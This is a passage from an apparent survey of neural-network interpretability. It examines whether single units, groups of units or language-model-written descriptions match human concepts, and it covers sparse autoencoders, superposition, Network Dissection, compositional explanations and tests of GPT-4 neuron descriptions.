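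The condition is weaker for several units together, which can separate a concept even from points that surround it, provided none of those points lie inside the concept's convex hull. Each unit excludes some of the other points, and in a finite dataset one unit per excluded point is always enough. But every unit in the group still covers the concept's whole hull, so if even one point outside the concept lies within that hull, no number of units can separate the two. Enlarging a dictionary, which tends to split broad features into narrower ones, adds boundaries but doesn't remove this obstacle.

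A layer with only one number makes the difference easy to see. Suppose three concepts occupy the intervals [0,1], [2,3] and [4,5], and all the data lie in these intervals. Four units are relevant:

| Unit is active when | [0,1] | [2,3] | [4,5] |
|---|---|---|---|
| x < 1.5 | active | inactive | inactive |
| x > 1.5 | inactive | active | active |
| x < 3.5 | active | active | inactive |
| x > 3.5 | inactive | inactive | active |

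The units in the first and last rows separate the two outer concepts. No single unit separates the middle concept, because it lies inside the hull of the other two, [0,5]. The two units in the middle rows separate it together, since they are active at the same time only between 1.5 and 3.5. If each interval holds a third of the data, either unit alone has a coverage of 1 and a purity of 0.5 for the middle concept, which gives an F1 of 0.67. Each unit is polysemantic, but the pair detects the middle concept with an F1 of 1.

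The pair also covers the empty stretches from 1.5 to 2 and from 3 to 3.5. If ν is uniform from 0 to 5, the pair's approximation error is one fifth. Moving the thresholds to 2 and 3 removes this error, except at the endpoints, which have no weight. An outer concept can also need a second unit for a tight fit. The unit for x < 1.5 is active on every negative number, so its error grows if ν gives negative numbers any weight.

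Tight approximation is possible only for a convex concept, ignoring differences to which ν gives no weight. A group's activation set is what remains after several flat cuts, which can't produce a dent or a hole. Such cuts can approximate any convex region as closely as we like, as a many-sided polygon approximates a disc, but this may take a great many of them. For a smooth, curved region in r dimensions, Zhang and colleagues bound the remaining error by a constant times m^(−2/(r−1)), where m is the number of units. Doubling the units divides this bound by four in a plane, but in 16 dimensions, halving the bound takes about 180 times as many units.

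These conditions affect the combinations that the scores in the first section did not settle. No group of units here can match the concept "in [0,1] or in [4,5]", because the middle concept lies inside that concept's hull. Whether a unit can match "cat or car" exactly likewise depends on what else lies between the cats and the cars in activation space.

The theorems assume that every data point belongs to one of finitely many concepts and that the weights can be chosen freely. They show what units could represent, which may differ from what training produces. On a small sample, the condition for separation can be too easy to satisfy. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can split 769 points in any way unless the points all lie in one hyperplane, so a perfect split of so few points is no evidence that the network distinguishes the concept.

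### How many units a vocabulary needs

Different concepts need different groups of units, which sets a minimum on the number of units. Suppose there are d units, C is the collection of concepts, |C| is its size, and each concept uses at most k units. The number of concepts cannot exceed the number of non-empty groups of up to k units. When k is small compared with d, this gives approximately

d ≥ (k! × |C|)^(1/k).

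For a million concepts with one unit each, d must be at least 1,000,000. With up to two units per concept, the minimum falls to the square root of 2,000,000, or about 1,414. With up to three, it is about 182.

The bound depends only on the number of groups, not on whether their activation sets have the right shapes. Suppose the million concepts are separate intervals on a line, like the three above. Each of the 999,999 gaps between neighbours needs one unit whose boundary faces left and another whose boundary faces right, for a total of 1,999,998 units. That is about 1,400 times the bound, even though no concept uses more than two units. Layers with many dimensions allow concepts to share more units, but how many more depends on where the concepts lie.

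### Superposition

A layer can have many more units reading it than it has dimensions. The superposition hypothesis holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders, traces the modern form of the idea to early work on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or other items. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small artificial networks in which superposition plainly occurred. According to *Scaling Monosemanticity*, this work established that superposition happens in at least some situations and prompted the attempts to undo it with learned dictionaries. Elhage and colleagues found that a network can compute with superposed features as well as store them.

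The theorems above explain why superposition depends on features being rare. For example, five features can be represented by arrows of length 1 in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart, with the layer's activation equal to the sum of the arrows for the features that are present. If exactly one feature is present at a time, the data are the five corners of a pentagon. A straight line can separate any corner from the other four, so five units can each detect a different feature from the two-dimensional activation without error.

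Now suppose two features occur together. Adding the arrow that ends at (1, 0) to either of the two arrows farthest from it gives (0.19, 0.59) or (0.19, −0.59). The hull of all points where the first arrow's feature is present therefore contains the segment from (0.19, 0) to (1, 0). But when that feature is absent, the two arrows next to it can add up to (0.62, 0), which lies on that segment. No group of units, however large, can then separate the feature, and by symmetry the same is true of the other four.

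*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* describes the favourable case as one with far more neurons than features active at once, far more features than neurons, and far more possible patterns of active features than features. With 10,000 features and at most three active at a time, there are about 167 billion possible patterns.

*The Ball and the Box* (2026) derives how many features a layer with d dimensions can store when k are active at once. If d is large enough compared with k, the number grows exponentially in d/k, so doubling d roughly squares it. For units that must detect combinations of features, setting the bias at a midpoint can reduce capacity to its fourth root, for example from 100 million features to 100.

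Computing with superposed features seems harder than storing them. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) summarises two constructions from 2024. Hänni and colleagues showed how a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit with a width of about d^(3/2), and Adler and Shavit reached nearly d² by applying a threshold after every stage. For d = 1,000, ignoring slower-growing factors, these are about 32,000 and a million features. These networks are hand-designed, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, found no proof that ordinary training produces anything like them. It also lists as an open question how to define capacity for features that causally affect the network's behaviour.

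### What trained units achieve

Zhang and colleagues first tested their framework on points in a plane, grouped into eight separate clusters of 10,000 points, and treated each cluster as a concept. They trained sparse autoencoders on the points, ranked the units by their F1 for a given concept, and intersected the activation sets of the best few. They compared ReLU autoencoders, in which a unit is active whenever its own score is positive, with Top-K autoencoders, in which the score must also be among the K highest for that input. A Top-K unit with a positive score can therefore be inactive because other units scored higher. The theorems about hulls apply directly only to the ReLU design.

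In the best case, one unit achieved an F1 of 1 for a cluster on the outside of the arrangement. For a cluster surrounded by others, the best single ReLU unit scored 0.405, and seven units together scored 0.887. With Top-K, the score rose from 0.441 for one unit to 0.958 for three. This is the pattern the theorems predict. However, one ReLU autoencoder needed three units even for the outer cluster, where F1 rose from 0.475 to 0.996, so a poorly placed set of units can make a simple concept look complicated. In a second dataset with overlapping clusters, five ReLU units raised the score of a cluster that overlapped three others from 0.28 to only 0.63.

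These results illustrate the theory more than they test it. Zhang and colleagues drew the two-dimensional concept regions themselves and, for the separate clusters, reported the best of ten training runs. Nobody can draw the region for "dog" in a real network, and its shape has to be found empirically.

They therefore repeated the exercise with ten classes of photographs, using 768-dimensional activations from the image network DINOv3, and with Yelp review sentences labelled by star rating. In one ReLU autoencoder, five units raised F1 for tench, a kind of fish, from 0.446 to 0.768. Three units raised it for one-star reviews from 0.541 to 0.590. Thirteen of the fifteen classes in the two datasets had their best ReLU score with several units, but twelve had their best overall score with a single Top-K unit. The Top-K result supports the idea of one unit per concept less than it seems to, because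 the activation set of a Top-K unit depends on its competitors' scores and can therefore have a shape that no unit could produce alone.

The results on photographs also suggest that training, rather than geometry, was often the limit. A linear classifier, which uses one flat boundary per class, reached an F1 of about 0.998, while the best groups of learned units reached 0.897 with Top-K and 0.752 with ReLU. The comparison favours the classifier, which was trained with the labels and tested on the same data, but a boundary close to the class existed and the autoencoders did not find it. However, when Zhang and colleagues removed every tench from the autoencoders' training data, a group of ReLU units that had learned pieces of other concepts still picked out tench with a purity of 0.94 and a coverage of 0.61.

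### From a concept to its units and back

Finding the best unit for a concept and finding the best concept for a unit are different searches that can produce different pairings. Zhang and colleagues describe the relation with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that pairs sets of objects with sets of attributes. Here the objects are inputs and the attributes are units. For a set of inputs S, let f(S) be all the units active on every member of S. For a set of units M, let g(M) be all the inputs on which every unit in M is active. A formal concept is a pair (S, M) in which M = f(S) and S = g(M), so each set determines the other.

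The six animal pictures from the first section can serve as an example. Unit u is active on the two dogs and the cat, as before. Add a unit v that is active on the cat, the bear and the monkey. There are four formal concepts:

| Inputs | Units active on all of them |
|---|---|
| all six animals | none |
| both dogs and the cat | u |
| the cat, the bear and the monkey | v |
| the cat | u and v |

Moving down to a smaller set of inputs can add units but never remove them. This ordering is called a concept lattice. "Dog" does not appear in it because u, the only unit active on both dogs, is also active on the cat, so going from "dog" to its units and back gives "pet". In general, g(f(S)) is the smallest set containing S that intersections of the available units can pick out. If it is larger than S, no intersection of these units picks out exactly S.

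Now suppose the network has only u, and the available words are "dog" and "cat". The best unit for "cat" is u, since there is no other. But the best word for u is "dog", which had the higher F1 in the first section. Someone looking for a cat unit would find u, and someone labelling u would call it a dog unit, without either making a mistake.

This happened often in the overlapping clusters. Zhang and colleagues chose the best group for each concept, then labelled that group with the concept that fitted it best. When g(f(S)) for a concept contained another whole concept, the label differed from the original concept in at least 80 per cent of cases. For concepts that lay inside another concept's set and contained none themselves, it differed in less than 5 per cent. The labels had no hierarchy, so the hierarchy in these results came from the positions of the clusters.

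A set in the lattice may also have no human name. Zhang and colleagues discuss an argument by Cammarata (2026) that an image-network unit known for responding to cats and cars detects a shape the two share. On their account, such a unit is polysemantic only relative to the human vocabulary.

Their largest test used 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The inputs were 168,964 tokens made up of English letters, and the concepts were the 26 possible first letters. For each letter, the researchers took the most selective unit that was active on at least 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. They counted a match if at least 70 per cent of the tokens activating the unit began with the letter. Only 5 per cent of the 936 pairs of autoencoder and letter passed. The figure was the same when they chose the unit with the best F1 instead. The model still contained the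 information, since a linear classifier identified the first letter of new tokens with 95.8 per cent accuracy.

Most units that failed were active on too many tokens. The unit for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and for other letters, the extra tokens often had the letter in second place. The units seem to have learned something like "this letter near the start", which is close to the human concept but has a different extension.

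Relations between concepts changed as well. Every token that begins with "tw" also begins with "t", but in one autoencoder the most selective unit for "tw" was the unit for "w". Across 58,104 pairs in which one human concept contained another, the units kept the two concepts distinct and properly nested in only 0.8 per cent. In 39 per cent, both concepts matched the same unit or two units with nearly the same activation set. In 29 per cent, neither unit's set contained the other's. For two-letter prefixes, this last figure was 27 per cent, but it fell to 1.4 per cent when the researchers replaced each prefix with a random set of the same number of tokens starting with the same letter, so small size alone does not explain the lack of nesting.

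## Comparing single units with labelled images

Most of the evidence on whether ordinary units match concepts comes from image networks. A person can outline every dog in a set of photographs, and a program can compare the outlines with the places where a channel is active. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used this comparison to score every channel of a network automatically. Much of the later work either extends this method or disputes what its scores mean.

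### How Network Dissection scores a channel

The reference sets come from Broden, which Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Texture and scene labels apply to whole images, and the rest apply to individual pixels. A pixel can have several labels, such as "cat", "leg" and "black" for a pixel on the leg of a black cat. An input is therefore a single position in an image, and the reference set for "cat" contains every position that shows part of a cat.

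The program runs the network on all the images and records each channel's activation at every position. It then sets a separate threshold for each channel so that only 0.5 per cent of the channel's activations exceed it. Activation maps are coarser than the labelled images, so the program enlarges them to the same size. The positions where a channel's enlarged map exceeds its threshold form the activation set A. The program computes the IoU between A and each reference set by dividing their total intersection over the dataset by their total union. For each concept, it uses only images with labels in that concept's category, such as materials.

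A channel counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, the channel counts as a detector only for the one with the highest IoU. Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts its channels detect, so ten airplane detectors add only one to the count.

The cut-off is low, though well above chance. If a concept covers 0.5 per cent of all positions, a channel passes if its coverage and purity are both just under 8 per cent. If the concept covers 5 per cent, the channel needs a purity of about 42 per cent but a coverage of only 4 per cent. A randomly active channel would score below 0.005 in both cases. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Their comparisons between networks are therefore better supported than the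 claim that any particular channel detects a concept.

### Results by layer and network

The most detailed results by layer are for AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers, in a version trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. People first described each channel after looking at the image patches that activated it most, and other raters checked the descriptions. The raters then saw 15 images with highlighted patches and judged whether a phrase fitted most of them, without knowing whether a person or Network Dissection had supplied it. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, break the results down by type of concept:

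| Layer | Channels with a valid human description | Of these, colour or texture | Of these, object | Raters accept human description | Raters accept Network Dissection label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

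Colours and textures dominate the early layers and objects the later ones. The automatic labels are best in the last layer, but even there they fall well short of the human descriptions. The raters saw only the strongest activations, so their approval is evidence that a channel's strongest activations fit its label, but it doesn't show how much of the concept the channel covers.

ResNet had the largest number of unique detectors of the network designs compared, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it. The training task also affected which concepts appeared. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs developed almost no colour detectors, because its inputs had no colour.

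Zhou and colleagues also followed the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet while they retrained it from recognising objects to recognising scenes. The labels of 139 channels stayed the same. The other 117 changed, one of them from white dogs to waterfalls. Of these, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture and 18 to one with a similar colour, but only 13 to a similar type of object. This suggests that many of these channels had been responding to a visual property that their first label only partly captured.

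### Rotating the channels

Bau and colleagues found that single channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer matched more concepts than random mixtures of those channels did. Matching a channel to a concept would mean little if any mixture did as well, and Szegedy and colleagues had reported no difference in interpretability between single units and random weighted sums of units. To test that claim, Bau and colleagues replaced the layer's 256 channels with 256 weighted sums of all the originals, choosing the weights so that the change was a random rotation of the axes in activation space. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it and classify every image exactly as before, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent.

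Zhou and colleagues repeated the rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, and the count dropped in both. They also retrained the later layers on rotated activations, and the network reached 51.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 51.9 per cent after the same retraining without rotation. So a network's ability to classify does not guarantee that its channels align with concepts. The test does not show whether a single channel matches a given concept better than the best mixture of channels. Researchers look for that mixture by training classifiers.

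*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown et al., 2022) offers an explanation based on the activation function. ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero, acts on each unit separately. Suppose two units have the totals (3, −1) for one input and (3, −2) for another. ReLU turns both pairs into (3, 0). Replacing the two units with their sum and difference before ReLU gives (2, 4) and (1, 5), which ReLU leaves unchanged. No fixed transformation can turn (3, 0) into both pairs, so this mixing before ReLU has no equivalent after it.

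Reordering the units before the ReLU has an equivalent change after it, and so does multiplying a unit's total by a positive number. Godfrey and colleagues prove that these changes and their combinations are the only invertible linear ones with such an equivalent. They are also exactly the changes that map the positive axes of single units to one another. A ReLU layer therefore singles out the axes of its units before any training.

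The theory predicts that rotation should not reduce the number of interpretable units where there is no activation function. Godfrey and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two networks that had no activation function at the output under test. Rotation reduced the number of interpretable units in the ordinary network but not in the other two, and it increased the number in one of them. Before rotation, those two networks already had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary one. Whether single units are more interpretable than rotated directions therefore depends on the design of the layer, and findings from ReLU layers may not carry over to other kinds of layer.

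### Freiesleben's objections

Freiesleben thinks the details of Network Dissection are much less convincing than its overall account. He points out that even the best examples in the paper have an IoU of no more than 0.30, and that Bau and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.04 without explaining why. The scores are low partly because the activation threshold caps the IoU at about 0.1 for a concept that covers 5 per cent of positions. Matching outlines is also harder than recognising objects. A channel that responds only to bus wheels could perfectly identify which images contain a bus and still miss most of the buses' pixels.

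This defence does not hold up well on whole images. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) examined the channels with the highest Network Dissection scores for "bus" in three networks. On average, pictures of buses activated these channels more than other pictures did. But for at least one channel, none of the 60 images that activated it most strongly had a bus label, and buses never made up as much as three quarters of the top 60. The dataset names only one thing per image, so some of these images may have shown a bus in the background, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result.

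Freiesleben also objects that only about a quarter of Broden's concepts match any channel in ResNet, the network with the most detectors. Two features of the method lower this number. Bau and colleagues compared architectures only at the last convolutional layer, while colours and textures mostly match channels in earlier layers. They also kept only the best label for each channel, which leaves out any concept that is never a channel's best match. In addition, a network has no obvious need for concepts that do not help with its task. The limits of the method are good reasons not to treat an unmatched concept as absent from the network, but they are not evidence that a single unit somewhere else represents it.

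The most serious objection is that IoU does not test a channel's functional role. Members of the same group later removed individual units, and Freiesleben puts the average drop in performance on the affected class at around 8 per cent, with one extreme case of 50 per cent. Defenders can reply that a network with 37 airplane channels should still work without one of them, which is plausible but inconsistent with the idea of one unit for one concept. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 would probably do little harm, but this does not follow. If the channels can stand in for one another, removing all of them could do far more damage than the single removals suggest.

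He also cites experiments by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a term to the training objective that either rewarded or penalized units for responding selectively to one class. Penalizing selectivity could improve performance, and rewarding it made performance worse. Networks evidently do not need highly selective units to classify well, which fits the result of retraining AlexNet on rotated activations.

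### Combining concepts with AND, OR and NOT

A low score may also mean that the label is too simple. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the threshold and the IoU score but allowed a label to be a logical formula. The extension of "water OR river" is the union of the two concepts' reference sets. AND gives the intersection, and NOT gives everything outside a set. There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. This starts with the ten best single concepts, combines each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats until the formulas reach a chosen length.

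"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" (Mu and Andreas, 2020) matched logical formulas of labelled concepts to the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. The average intersection over union (IoU) rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Network Dissection had labelled one channel "bullring" with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that included pitches, courts and baseball fields but excluded football fields raised the IoU to 0.17, so the channel seems to respond to sports grounds in general.

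Longer formulas can hardly fail to score better, because the search can always keep a shorter one. Adding a concept with OR increases the IoU whenever the concept does not overlap the formula and

|A ∩ K| / |K \ A| > current IoU,

where K is the new concept's reference set. At an IoU of 0.059, this requires the channel to be active on only about 6 per cent of K. A formula can therefore pick up many concepts that the channel mostly ignores. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, warn that length inflates the score, and they recommend reporting coverage and purity separately.

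Formulas also give different labels to many channels that would otherwise share one. With single concepts, only 42 per cent of the labels in Mu and Andreas's network belonged to just one channel, and 15 channels had the label "pool table". With formulas of up to three concepts, 97 per cent of the labels were unique. Some of this increase must reflect real differences between channels, but with so many more formulas available, even small accidental differences are enough to produce different labels.

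Mu and Andreas used the formulas to predict mistakes. One channel that contributed to the class "swimming hole" responded to water that was not blue. When they made the water in a picture blue, the prediction changed to "grotto", and the same edit caused errors in several other networks. In a language model that classified whether one sentence followed from another, they found a neuron that responded to "nobody" in the second sentence. Changing "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" made the model wrongly predict a contradiction. These tests support the labels better than an IoU does because they use new inputs. However, they change the input rather than the unit, so other units may cause some of the effect.

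Beam search can miss the best formula. Suppose a channel is active exactly where two broad concepts overlap. Each concept alone may score too low to rank among the ten candidates the search keeps, and then the search never tries their combination, although it would match perfectly. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents an algorithm that avoids this. It separates positions with one label from positions with several and uses the counts to calculate the highest IoU a formula could reach as it grows. It can then discard groups of formulas that cannot beat the best one so far. When concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 per cent of the explanations from beam search were not the best available. The algorithm guarantees the highest IoU only among formulas of a certain form on one labelled dataset, so the guarantee does not extend to concepts that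 the dataset lacks.

The usual threshold also ignores all but the highest 0.5 per cent of a channel's activations. La Rosa and colleagues divided each channel's non-zero activations into several ranges and searched for a separate formula for each. The labels changed with the range, and preliminary experiments suggested that the network used several ranges in its decisions. A unit that seems uninterpretable at its highest activations may therefore match a concept at lower ones.

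### Methods that do without outlines

*CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating descriptions of units, notes that Network Dissection and compositional explanations need images with outlined concepts and mainly suit convolutional channels. INVERT, which Bykov, Kopf and colleagues introduced in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023), needs only labels for whole images. It scores a concept by the AUC, which is the probability that a random image of the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every image of the concept activates the unit more strongly than every image without it. INVERT can also score logical formulas, and it includes a significance test for whether chance could explain the difference.

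The AUC does not depend on a threshold, but it can be high for a unit with very low purity. Suppose one image in a thousand shows a concept, and a unit that is either on or off responds to 90 per cent of these images and 1 per cent of the rest. Its AUC is 0.945, yet only about 8 per cent of the images that activate it show the concept. The significance test does not solve this problem, because with enough images even a tiny difference becomes significant. INVERT measures how well a unit discriminates, but does not establish whether the unit's activation set equals the concept's extension.

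In concept induction, an analyst collects some images that strongly activate a unit and some that do not, and an algorithm looks for a description that covers the first group and excludes the second. The algorithm searches an ontology, a structured vocabulary that records relations such as "every chair is a piece of furniture". If the activating images show chairs, tables and beds, the algorithm can find "furniture" even though nobody gave the images that label.

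A unit's label may fit many images that don't activate the unit, or the unit may respond to images outside the label. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measures how often units respond to images outside their labels at several activation thresholds. This rate, the error margin, is only meaningful together with its threshold, because a higher threshold removes some of these responses but also some responses to images that fit the label. The error margin also differs from impurity, which depends on how common the concept is in the network's input images.

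### Pure or complete, but not both

Gale and colleagues asked whether units that others had called object detectors were both pure and complete. They recorded how more than 5,000 units in the last three hidden layers of AlexNet responded to 721,536 photographs that the network had classified correctly. They compared several measures of selectivity on the same units.

One measure came from a 2015 study by Bolei Zhou and colleagues, which called a unit an object detector if more than three quarters of its 60 strongest images showed the same thing. Another compares the average activation μ_A on a class with the average μ_B on all other images:

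(μ_A − μ_B) / (μ_A + μ_B).

A score of 0.9 means the first average is 19 times the second. By these standards, AlexNet seems to have many detectors. In one layer, 14 units had a purity above 0.9 on their top 60 images, and 1,487 units scored above 0.9 on the comparison of averages.

A unit can pass as a detector of a concept on its strongest images and still have low coverage. One unit passed easily as a detector of monarch butterflies because they made up 59 of its 60 strongest images. But the photographs included 1,241 monarch butterflies, so its coverage at that threshold was about 5 per cent and its F1 only 0.09. The unit did not respond at all to 72 of the butterflies.

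Lowering the threshold improves coverage but reduces purity. Gale and colleagues also chose the threshold that maximised the share of butterflies above it minus the share of other images above it. They reported that more than 99 per cent of the images above this threshold were not butterflies, though their other figures for the unit imply a slightly lower percentage. This method of choosing a threshold tends to give low purity for rare classes, and butterflies made up fewer than one in 500 of the photographs. An intermediate threshold might give a better F1, but it could not give a perfect match, because no unit ranked all members of a class above all other images. The best result was a unit that ranked 8 per cent of the monarch butterflies above all other images.

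Gale and colleagues also showed people artificial images that an algorithm generated to activate single units as strongly as possible. In two of the hidden layers, fewer than 5 per cent of units had images in which at least 80 per cent of viewers saw a familiar object. For the output units, which training assigns to particular classes, the figure was 59 per cent. The hidden-layer result looks much worse than the 114 object channels in the last layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, but the raters there saw patches of real photographs, which are easier to recognise.

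Some networks do contain units that are both pure and complete. Bowers and colleagues found units in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, that responded more to every instance of a letter or word than to anything else. These units appeared when the network had to remember several words at once, but not when it learned them one at a time. Bowers and colleagues think the units help keep the patterns for different words from blending together. This problem does not arise in image classifiers, though Gale and colleagues acknowledge that the small size of the recurrent networks could also explain the difference between the two kinds of network.

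### Units with several unrelated concepts

Low purity may mean that a unit responds to one concept imprecisely, or that it responds to several. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 randomly chosen channels and their ten-concept formulas, and judged 40 of the channels (31 per cent) to be polysemantic. One channel that contributed to the class "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". The same edit did not have this effect on other networks, which suggests that the combination was specific to this one.

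The estimate that 31 per cent of channels are polysemantic depends on which concepts count as unrelated. Among the 88 channels that Mu and Andreas considered meaningful, 28 had formulas whose words had no obvious connection. One responded to cradles, buses and fire escapes, and they counted it as meaningful because all three have vertical rails, a concept that Broden lacks. Anyone who missed these connections would have put the polysemantic share at 53 per cent. Cammarata's recent reinterpretation of the cat-and-car unit as a detector of a shared shape illustrates that the reverse error is equally possible.

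Generated images provide weaker evidence. For one well-known unit, they appear to show cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies, depending on the algorithm's starting point and exact objective. Freiesleben doubts that a few such images are representative of what the unit does, and notes that viewers tend to look for familiar concepts in them. The igloo test is more convincing because the formula came from labelled photographs and correctly predicted what the network would do with a new one.

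## Testing verbal descriptions of what a unit responds to

A labelled dataset limits the possible answers to the concepts it labels. Broden, for example, has no label for vertical rails. Language models remove this limit because they can produce descriptions, in ordinary words, of the inputs that activate a unit. But someone has to decide which inputs a description covers before it can be compared with the unit's activation set, and most of the problems with these methods come from that step.

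### Simulating a unit from its description

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) produced descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They ran 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they took the five excerpts with the highest activation on any single token and gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens and activations. GPT-4 wrote a short description, such as "days of the week". Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) summarise this procedure in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*.

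To score the description, a second copy of GPT-4 acted as a simulator. It received the description and some new excerpts, and it predicted the neuron's activation on each token. With s for the predicted activations, a for the real ones and a bar for an average, the score is the correlation

Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)²).

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activations and about 0 if the two are unrelated. Unlike IoU, it needs no threshold. Most neurons are rarely active, so a few random excerpts might contain no activations to predict. The usual score therefore came from ten excerpts, five with very high activations and five chosen at random.

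OpenAI's announcement of the same title reported that more than 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8, but that the vast majority scored poorly. When Lee and colleagues repeated the procedure on random neurons with a weaker simulator, the average score was about 0.12. Scores may be low because single neurons are hard to describe. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, Bills and colleagues searched one layer for weighted sums of neurons that GPT-4 could describe well. The weighted sums scored 0.72 on average, compared with 0.15 for the layer's individual neurons. But the search optimised the score itself, so some of this gain may come from weaknesses in the score.

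### The test of Huang and colleagues

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions as claims about extensions. On their account, a description E denotes a set of strings, S(E). For "years between 2000 and 2003", the set contains "2000" and "2001" but also "the year before 2002" and endless other phrases, so a test can use only a finite part of it. If Q is the set of test strings and a(q) is the neuron's activation on string q, the claim is that

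for every q in Q, a(q) > 0 if and only if q is in S(E).

This claim is the equation A = E from the first section, with a threshold of zero and Q as the domain. It fails if the neuron is inactive on "2001", which lowers its coverage, or active on "pizza", which lowers its purity.

Huang and colleagues tested for each kind of failure separately. To find missed instances, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each one. To find activations outside the description, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether each string fit. They checked the results by hand, found more than 95 per cent of the sentences valid and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. For descriptions about spelling, they used a small program instead of GPT-3.5, which has no direct access to the letters inside a token.

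The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which are about the best-described 0.6 per cent of the network. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. These terms are defined as in Oikarinen and colleagues' work, so precision is coverage and recall is purity. On average, half of the strings that activated a neuron fell outside its description. The average F1 was 0.56, which corresponds to an IoU of about 0.39. When the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons, F1 was 0.00, so the descriptions are not arbitrary, but they are still far from correct even for the neurons that the original score ranked highest.

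Among these 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1. All of the neurons had original scores between 0.8 and 1, and even a useful measure may fail to rank cases within such a narrow range. The result gives no reason to think that a neuron with a score of 0.95 has a better description than one with 0.8, but it doesn't show whether either has a better description than a neuron with 0.1.

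Huang and colleagues also show how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose the description is "year 2000 and 2001" but the neuron is active only on "2000". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so they fit the description. Only an excerpt with "2001" can reveal the mistake, and it has to turn up among the five random ones. If a share p of all excerpts contain "2001", the probability of this is

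1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

If one excerpt in a thousand is of this kind, the chance of catching the error is about 0.5 per cent. A test that draws its examples from S(E) reveals the error immediately, because half of the examples contain "2001" and the neuron's coverage is 0.5.

The errors suggest what some of the neurons respond to. One neuron described as "days of the week" also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and tended not to activate on weekdays without "on", such as "Thursday" at the start of a sentence. Its activation set seems to depend on a grammatical context that the description omits. For at least 6 of 100 descriptions that the researchers inspected, the neuron also responded to the opposite of the described concept, such as "above" as well as "below". Most of the other unexpected activations were unrelated to the description but still formed a coherent group,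 as expected of polysemantic neurons.

### Pooling neurons with similar descriptions

A poor match might mean only that several neurons share the concept. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the combined activations of the neurons whose descriptions were closest in meaning to a given description, and another on those of randomly chosen neurons.

| Neurons | F1, random neurons | F1, neurons with similar descriptions | Lead |
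|---|---|---|---|
| 1, without a classifier | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.04 |

Huang and colleagues infer from the shrinking lead that the first few neurons already included most of the relevant ones. But sixteen random neurons did almost as well as sixteen chosen for their descriptions, which suggests that by that stage the descriptions gave little help in locating the concept. The values in the last row may not be impressive in either column, because a detector that was always active would have an F1 of 0.67 if half of the test strings fell under the description. Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons affected the model's output, and the results were even less encouraging.

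### Two checks on the scores

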